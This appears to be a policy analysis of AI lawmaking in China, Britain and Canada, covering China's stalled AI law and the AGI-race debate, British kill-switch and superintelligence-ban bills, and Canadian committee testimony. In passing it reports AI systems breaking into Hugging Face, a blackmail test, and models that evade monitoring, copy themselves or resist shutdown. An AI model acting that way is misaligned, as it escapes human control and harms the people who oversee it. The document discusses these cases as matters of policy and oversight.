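A few months after ChatGPT's release, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards an AI law. Scholars soon published their own draft, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) discusses. The official version's priority in the government's legislative plans has since risen and fallen. National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the State Council's plan for 2026.

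| Plan | Place of AI legislation |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 and 2024 | A draft AI law, among the bills in preparation |
| State Council, 2025 | A general promise of AI legislation, but no named law |
| NPC Standing Committee, 2026 | AI's "healthy development", among projects that still need research and drafting |
| State Council, 2026 | A promise of faster, comprehensive AI legislation, but no AI law among 14 bills to submit or 28 in preparation |

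The Standing Committee's plan has 34 bills ready for debate in 2026, on subjects from bankruptcy to Antarctica, and none is about AI.

One reason for the delay is that officials have not agreed on what kind of law they want. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told 环球时报 (*Global Times*, 2026) that they still had to study at what level and in what form to legislate. Li Shiliang, a deputy and lawyer, complained in the same report that the existing rules were fragmented and that no higher law set general principles. He Jie, a member of the advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, suggested letting cities legislate first, as Shenzhen did in 2022. The justice minister promised faster research on an AI law, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). On 3 November a planning official again said the government was speeding up AI legislation.

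In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research, develop training data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. It gives companies no new duties and sets no penalties, so regulators still depend on their own rules to punish developers.

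Zhao listed the Cybersecurity Law amendment under national and public security, next to laws on atomic energy and hazardous chemicals, but described it without mentioning AI. The law was a security law before the amendment added AI to it, so a security label in China is weaker evidence of alarm about AI than it would be in Congress.

### What "security" covers

Chinese officials use *anquan*, which means both safety and security, for a wide range of dangers. National standards for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin translate, list political content among the main risks, including content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the nation's image or undermines national unity. The standards also require companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day.

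Regulators are extending this approach. In November 2026, the National Data Administration published a draft that would forbid AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or contradicts mainstream values, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (*國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展*, 2026). Under the draft, a company could reduce its liability by citing reasonable precautions it had taken.

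The five-year plan also treats AI as a tool for keeping order. EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, calls for using AI in public security management, monitoring and early warning, and command and decision-making. Its governance chapter names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as abuses of the technology. The chapter contains little about rogue systems or stolen chips, which an American reader might expect under "AI security".

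Other official documents mention loss of control, usually in a sentence or two. The standards for generative AI tell companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. In September 2025 a revised national framework for AI safety added the prevention of loss of control to its principles. The Five-Year Plan doesn't use the phrase, but it promises risk management over an AI system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, traces this language to remarks that Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in April 2025.

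The same analysis collects statements from the March 2026 session. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, said AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, a delegate to the advisory body who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with superhuman abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. His company stands to gain from such fears. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed an emergency system for AI with regular drills, but none of them proposed a pause.

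Officials became more specific after the summer's incidents at American companies. At the November briefing, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main planning agency, promised safety standards for every stage of a model's life and said developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. She also promised transition periods and test schemes with lighter rules to avoid stifling companies (凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026)). SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean news report, interprets the announcement as a response to worldwide fears about loss of control. The timing fits, but the government had already put lifecycle risk management into the Five-Year Plan in March, before the incidents.

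### Comparing American and Chinese statements

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin tried to find out whether experts and officials in the two countries worry about the same things. They searched for public statements on extreme risks, prioritizing those by government officials, senior academics and people at leading companies. Their Chinese searches started with the usual term for general AI, and they added words such as "existential risk" and "alignment" as they found them. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

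Wasil and Durgin found people in both countries who feared AGI, runaway self-improvement and systems that escape human control. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. The most noticeable difference was the Chinese concern with politically forbidden content. Wasil and Durgin also described the Chinese scholars who spoke of existential risk as an influential minority.

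The study shows that the loss-of-control argument exists in both countries but not how common it is, because it collected only statements that acknowledged such risks and did not search systematically. The Americans it quotes include several senators and a member of the House. Its Chinese examples on safety come from four scholars or groups of scholars and one official standard, and none comes from a member of the NPC. The Chinese scholars have much less influence over the law than a senator has, so they are not counterparts of the American legislators.

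### Is Beijing racing to build AGI?

Critics complained in 2024 that the commission had called for a Manhattan Project without offering evidence that China was racing to develop advanced AI. More evidence has appeared since. The most direct is the planners' promise in the Five-Year Plan to explore "pathways towards general AI".

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* translates the same phrase as "AGI" and calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since 2023. It adds that the Chinese term can mean either AGI or AI with general uses, and that "exploring pathways" implies no date. In a March 2026 USCC paper, Ngor Luong favours the second meaning, writing that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI that serves goals such as higher factory productivity, without requiring it to equal human intelligence. The USCC had earlier asked Congress to race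 China to AGI, but under Luong's definition China's official goal is something else.

Newer targets show more clearly what Chinese planners mean by their 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The head of the planning commission expects AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030, the same figure the 2017 plan gave for such industries. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy. The original target, in the "AI+" policy that the State Council (2025) issued in August 2025, is for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach 90 per cent adoption. All of these targets measure output or use, so China could meet them with AI far short of AGI, and building AGI would not guarantee meeting them.

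Chan told the House China committee in April that robots and other "embodied AI" were a key target for Beijing's $138 billion venture capital fund. He described one Chinese effort as "Manhattan Project-like", but its goal is a semiconductor industry that can do without foreign suppliers. In the Five-Year Plan, planners have so far promised only to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. This is still better evidence of a race than the robot funding, because such clusters could train frontier models.

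Provincial subsidies can have little to do with an AI race. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, but that data centres there were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. A government rushing to train the largest possible model would not leave so much computing power idle, unless the chips there were unsuitable for the work.

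Chan concluded that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and that China is competing instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Spending is consistent with this. Luong cites 2025 estimates of at least $350 billion by four American technology companies and less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers, though another estimate puts Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. The largest American training run she lists for 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3% as many.

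These figures show that China was behind, but it could still badly want to win the race. Chan attributed Chinese companies' focus on efficiency partly to the shortage of chips under American export controls. Luong left open whether China had chosen its approach or adapted to necessity. If it adapted to necessity, the chip controls may be keeping China out of a race to AGI, and lifting them could start one. If it chose its approach, the controls matter less than their supporters think. Luong also warned that they do little to stop Chinese companies from collecting industrial data.

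Other observers also noticed the planners' caution. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer technology, but warned that this would not guarantee success. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang pointed to the plan's emphasis on regulating new industries, which she thinks outsiders often overlook.

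### The state, the companies and the military

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "China" as a single actor.

| | What it appears to want | Closest thing to a race for AGI | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| State planners | AI throughout the economy, chips made at home | The phrase on general AI, the study of huge clusters | Secret projects, leaders' private views |
| Companies | Users, customers and, for some, AGI | DeepSeek's and Alibaba's talk of AGI | How much computing power goes to frontier research |
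| Military | AI for defence and attack | Long-standing interest in AI weapons and planning | Nearly all programmes and budgets |

The best evidence for the race comes from the companies, notably Alibaba's superintelligence plan. But Chan compared the $53 billion Alibaba would spend over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Talking about AGI also attracts investors and researchers, so company leaders, like their American counterparts, have a commercial reason to do it.

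The Chinese military's interest in AI is old and well documented, and the 2017 plan included military uses. Most of the uses that worry American officials, such as drones, cyberattacks and faster decisions in battle, do not require AGI. An army that wanted AGI would probably need AI companies' engineers and chips, which would make a large project harder to hide.

The clearest evidence for the race argument would be a central agency with its own budget and orders to build AGI, or a decision to move scarce chips from many users to one or two laboratories. The chips that the Commerce Department approved for Alibaba would also have been a useful test. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 75,000 H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, about 15 times what Qwen3-Max needed and about half of Grok 4's total. Using them for one huge training run would have supported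 the race argument, while renting them out to thousands of factories and shops would have supported Chan. Few of the chips seem to have reached China, so nobody has seen how Alibaba would have used them.

On the public evidence, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state is mainly pursuing industrial use and independence in chips. Helberg claimed more than this in 2024. There is still a danger, because a Chinese company could reach AGI without a national project, as American companies expect to do, and Beijing could then take control of it.

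### How Beijing answers Washington

Chinese media tend to question the motives behind American reports more than their facts. When the commission published its August 2026 report on Chinese data, Guancha called the commission a hawkish body that was hyping the subject, and its headline mocked the Americans for wanting to copy China so soon after their visit. But the article repeated the report's main claims about China's strengths in factory data and robots, which were flattering to China, without disputing any of them.

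Denis Simon, the technology analyst quoted in that article, thought Beijing saw risks and little strategic benefit in letting executives of leading companies speak candidly with the commissioners. That caution has a downside for Beijing too, because those executives could give members of Congress first-hand evidence against the idea of a race to AGI.

The Phoenix article on the November briefing used American events in a similar way, describing OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking incidents before presenting China's planned rules as a model for the world. It also boasted that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of global downloads over the past year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. Officials simply deny accusations of espionage, as a Foreign Ministry spokesman did in the case of Alice Huang.

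China may respond to American policy partly through law. The State Council's 2026 list includes regulations on supply-chain security and on foreign laws that reach improperly into other countries. American export controls are an obvious target of the second, especially if Congress passes the MATCH Act, which would set rules for foreign toolmakers. Unlike the AI law, both regulations have a named drafting body and a place on the year's main list.

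The Chinese government has also shown some interest in cooperation. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round of talks is due in November. At the September briefing, Wang asked governments to coordinate on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to risks. These steps resemble the information-sharing that Chan proposed to Congress, but neither government has offered to limit what its companies build.

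Beijing's goals suggest which limits it might accept. If Chan is right, a pause on AGI would barely affect the Five-Year Plan, since none of its targets depends on AGI. Beijing would find it much harder to accept a pause at the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such a pause would have stopped the training of Qwen3-Max, and Chinese companies build the cheap models that planners want in factories and offices partly by adapting large models like it.

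## The same debate in the British and Canadian parliaments

Members of Congress can argue about winning an AI race because the United States is ahead, but Britain and Canada are not contenders. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Cohere, Canada's best-known developer, builds models well behind the frontier. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, opened a hearing on 14 April 2026 by calling the United States and China the two dominant players and listing Britain's strengths as research, safety and applied AI, according to the transcript.

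In both countries ministers sit in Parliament and largely control its agenda, so a bill the government opposes almost never becomes law. Members who want a change use debates, questions and committee reports to pressure ministers.

### Westminster before the breach

Members of the British Parliament were discussing loss of control months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, led a debate on AI safety, in which he included the danger of AI escaping human control. Members cannot vote on the subject of such a debate, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record. The minister began the reply with economic growth and new zones for AI investment.

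On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, raised the subject in the unelected House of Lords. He cited the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, who had warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". This source was harder to accuse of self-interest than the company and the advocacy group that had given the warnings in Congress in June 2025.

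Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked his party's government to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. The minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI, according to *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026). This resembles the mild race argument, but it is weaker coming from Britain. Wide use of AI might help the country defend itself against hackers, but it would give ministers no control over a system built in California.

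On 3 February Lord Leong, answering for the government, told peers that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security. Ministers thus accepted that superintelligence was a security question but rejected a moratorium. They relied for evidence on the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models.

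### Cut off by an ally

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, whose members come from both houses, does not appear to have held a separate inquiry into advanced AI, but its March 2026 report on the wider strategy covered related issues. The committee's *MPs and Lords call for more clarity on Government's plan* describes members' concern about how heavily Britain depends on the United States for nuclear weapons, intelligence and conventional defence. Members wanted closer ties with "middle powers" such as Canada, so that competition between the United States and China would not squeeze Britain. They also doubted that ministers were correctly balancing trade with China against security risks.

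In June a letter from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic cut British users off from the company's two best models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the restrictions in a July report on science diplomacy. The committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* quotes its chair, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, warning that Britain could lose access "at the whim of its partners".

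Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* explains that the government had treated sovereignty as leverage, meaning that Britain could hold something its partners need without owning every part of the technology. The June episode is good evidence against relying on such leverage alone, because British users lost access overnight even though Britain had one of the world's best testing institutes.

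Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, made the same point to ITPro, saying that reliance on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Civo would gain customers if the government agreed, but the Anthropic case shows that such a power exists.

### A kill switch for data centres, and a ban

In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a kill switch of another kind, as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes how it would work:

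1. Operators of British data centres would install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular drills.
2. If an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, a minister could order the operator to switch off the system or the whole site.
3. The operator would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the order in the High Court.
4. Before restarting, the operator would have to reduce the risk and monitor for further incidents.

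Ted Lieu's American bill directs its orders at the company that runs the model, while Sobel's amendment covers the buildings, the part of the system that British law can easily reach. Eleven MPs backed the amendment, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords in September, and the government refused it. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and reports the government's argument that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. That objection is sound if the danger comes from a laboratory abroad, but it does not answer the supporters' other case, in which a dangerous system is running in a British data centre. The amendment's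 practical weakness is that large data centres serve many customers, so shutting a whole site could cut off hospitals and banks along with the dangerous system.

Sobel introduced a broader measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says the bill would ban superintelligence, create criminal offences, restrict work leading up to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

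The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to subvert, displace or get around the human authorities responsible. The scope of the ban therefore depends entirely on the security argument, whereas Sanders and Casar define most of what they would ban by comparing AI with human ability. The British definition would not cover an AI that surpassed human mathematicians but posed no such threat. But an official would have to judge in advance whether a system could subvert the authorities, so in practice the ban would depend on the rules about earlier work.

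Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. That is roughly one in twenty members of the two houses. The government called a ban the wrong approach, but Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it left room for narrower measures on national security risks.

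### From voluntary testing to the prime minister

On 13 October Byrne's committee, by then covering science as well as business, questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four companies, then officials. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the companies disagreed. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic wanted mandatory rules, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory rules, starting with incident reporting. When asked whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing regulators.

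Duff Gordon also cited OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that it takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. The example is fair, but OpenAI alone made the decision. Henry de Zoete, who directs the AI Security Institute, told members that he could not stop a company from releasing a model he thought dangerous. Cat Little, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

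The government did address AI in its cyber bill, through an amendment of 19 October on incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. This puts the loss-of-control argument into the operative text of a government bill. Commentators disagree about how much the amendment does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect and test AI developers anywhere in the world and to punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, calls it a power to gather information after an incident, and complains that near misses would go unreported unless companies volunteered them. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. The amendment's effect is still uncertain, since Smith's and Miller's accounts are opinion pieces and the government plans further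 regulations and consultation. The bill had not passed by the beginning of December.

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own answer on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to see models before release, to require reports of incidents or to halt a deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarizes the committee's proposed remedy as a new law and a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training and suspend services. The committee conceded that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction build most of the best models. A British regulator could keep such a model off the British market, but it could pause training only in Britain. Ministers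 normally reply to committee reports within two months.

Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that AI which builds its successors without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that abilities might outrun the means to control them. He also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months together, though greater awareness may explain part of the rise. He set out four principles:

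- People must stay in control at every level and be able to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check them, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He also had a new cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

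This comes close to securitization by Floyd's standard, although the change so far consists of money, diplomacy and a committee, with no new legal powers over developers. The change had other causes besides the letter. A cyberattack had just crippled the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham had been talking to the heads of AI companies, some of whom told him they wanted governments to step in.

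### Witnesses in Ottawa

Canada's government had proposed a law on high-risk AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. That June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. He made the statement before the hearings described here, so it is weak evidence of how ministers would answer the witnesses now.

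The Commons ethics committee, which deals with privacy and access to information, began a study of AI in September 2025. Its main sessions on loss of control included these:

| Date | Witnesses | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | Malo Bourgon | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 1 December 2025 | Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour | Conjecture, an AI company |
| 26 January 2026 | Wyatt Tessari L'Allié | AI Governance and Safety Canada |
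| The next meeting | David Krueger; Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark; Philippe Dufresne | University of Montreal; Future of Life Institute; federal Privacy Commissioner |

In November a member raised the blackmail test of Anthropic's model that Jack Clark had described to Congress. The member accepted that the test was a simulation but stressed that nobody had asked the model to use blackmail (openparliament.ca). The member then asked Bourgon about the fear, attributed to the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio, that systems trained to finish tasks without supervision may treat being switched off as an obstacle.

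Tessari L'Allié told members that they could deal with each harm as it appeared, or look at what the leading laboratories were trying to build and prepare for it. In the French transcript from the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026), he recommends his group's white paper, a plan for an AI crisis. In separate testimony published by the Parliament of Canada, a witness told a committee that had studied the failed act that some AI abilities posed an unacceptable risk, including systems evading monitoring, rewriting their own code and copying themselves. Chinese national standards single out much the same abilities.

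The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) describes a witness before the Canadian Senate in April who wanted the federal government to recognize superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, Krueger praised Canadian lawmakers for calling for an international prohibition.

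All but one of the witnesses in the table work for groups or companies that warn of extreme risk, or have campaigned on it themselves. Their sessions show what the committee wanted to hear about, but not what Canadian experts as a whole believe, let alone government policy. Formal recommendations were slow to arrive. According to Giuliani (2026), the Commons industry committee finished its hearings on AI on 16 June and was expected to report in the autumn, and the Senate's social affairs committee has until 31 December to report.

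The same few organizations appear in the debates in all three countries. ControlAI helped Hunt prepare for his debate, backed Sobel's amendment and wrote his bill, and says it has given a draft ban to congressional offices of both parties. Bourgon spoke to the Canadian committee a year before he spoke at Ro Khanna's shadow hearing. Some of the resemblance between these debates therefore comes from shared campaigners, and the rest comes from incidents that happened the same summer.

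### China and America seen from the middle

| | Congress | British Parliament | Canadian committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A rival to beat and a supplier to distrust | A supplier to distrust, and a necessary party to any agreement | No clear position in the testimony on loss of control |
| Dependence on American firms | A source of American strength | A security risk | Sovereignty over data is among the Senate study's subjects |
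| Remedy for loss of control | Mostly bills on American companies | Bills from members, diplomacy from ministers | Calls for a ban, including an international one |

Byrne's committee worried that cheap Chinese open-weight models would spread through the British economy and be hard to control once released. Moolenaar and Garbarino reached a similar conclusion two days later in Washington. But the committee did not treat competition between countries as a race to win. When it invited the companies to testify, it asked what would stop that competition from producing "a race to the bottom in safety".

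The fear of depending on America complicates the British case against Chinese models. Onwurah's committee worried about the kind of dependence that supporters of chip sales to China see as an advantage for America. A British company that had downloaded a Chinese model would have kept it in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access to theirs. The Chinese model would have replaced the risk of a sudden cut-off with the risk of hidden flaws. An open model from a friendly country would reduce both risks, which may be why the British journalist Tom Ough wants Britain to build on open-weight models and add data centres.

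### What a smaller state can do

Britain has the most to offer in testing. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million. This funding gives ministers a view of the risks that does not come from the companies, which Burnham used in November. But a company that dislikes the results can still stop sharing its models with the institute.

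**Buying and market rules** reach further. By Smith's reading, the cyber bill could cover an AI developer based anywhere as a critical supplier if an energy company relies on its model. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, ministers also proposed rules for high-risk vendors, the label Britain once gave Huawei, and a scheme that might require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

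A small market has limited bargaining power, however. Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. Supplier rules also work badly on a downloaded Chinese model, since the developer may have no contract with the user and no office in Britain. Officials would have to regulate the company that uses the model.

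Convening is the boldest of these options. In November 2023, Britain got the United States and China to sign a non-binding declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The Manchester Compact would need both governments' support in the G20, which works by consensus and in September endorsed principles advising against new AI regulators. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. The summit is due in November 2027, which is a long time to wait if Burnham is right that the tipping point is near.

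Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* compare his role to Harold Macmillan's between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan helped bring about the 1963 nuclear test ban, but Britain had its own bomb and signed as one of three powers accepting limits on their own tests. Canada, by contrast, invited governments willing to ban landmines to Ottawa in 1996, and a treaty followed within fourteen months without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty still protected people wherever its members cleared their mines, but a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would leave out the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.
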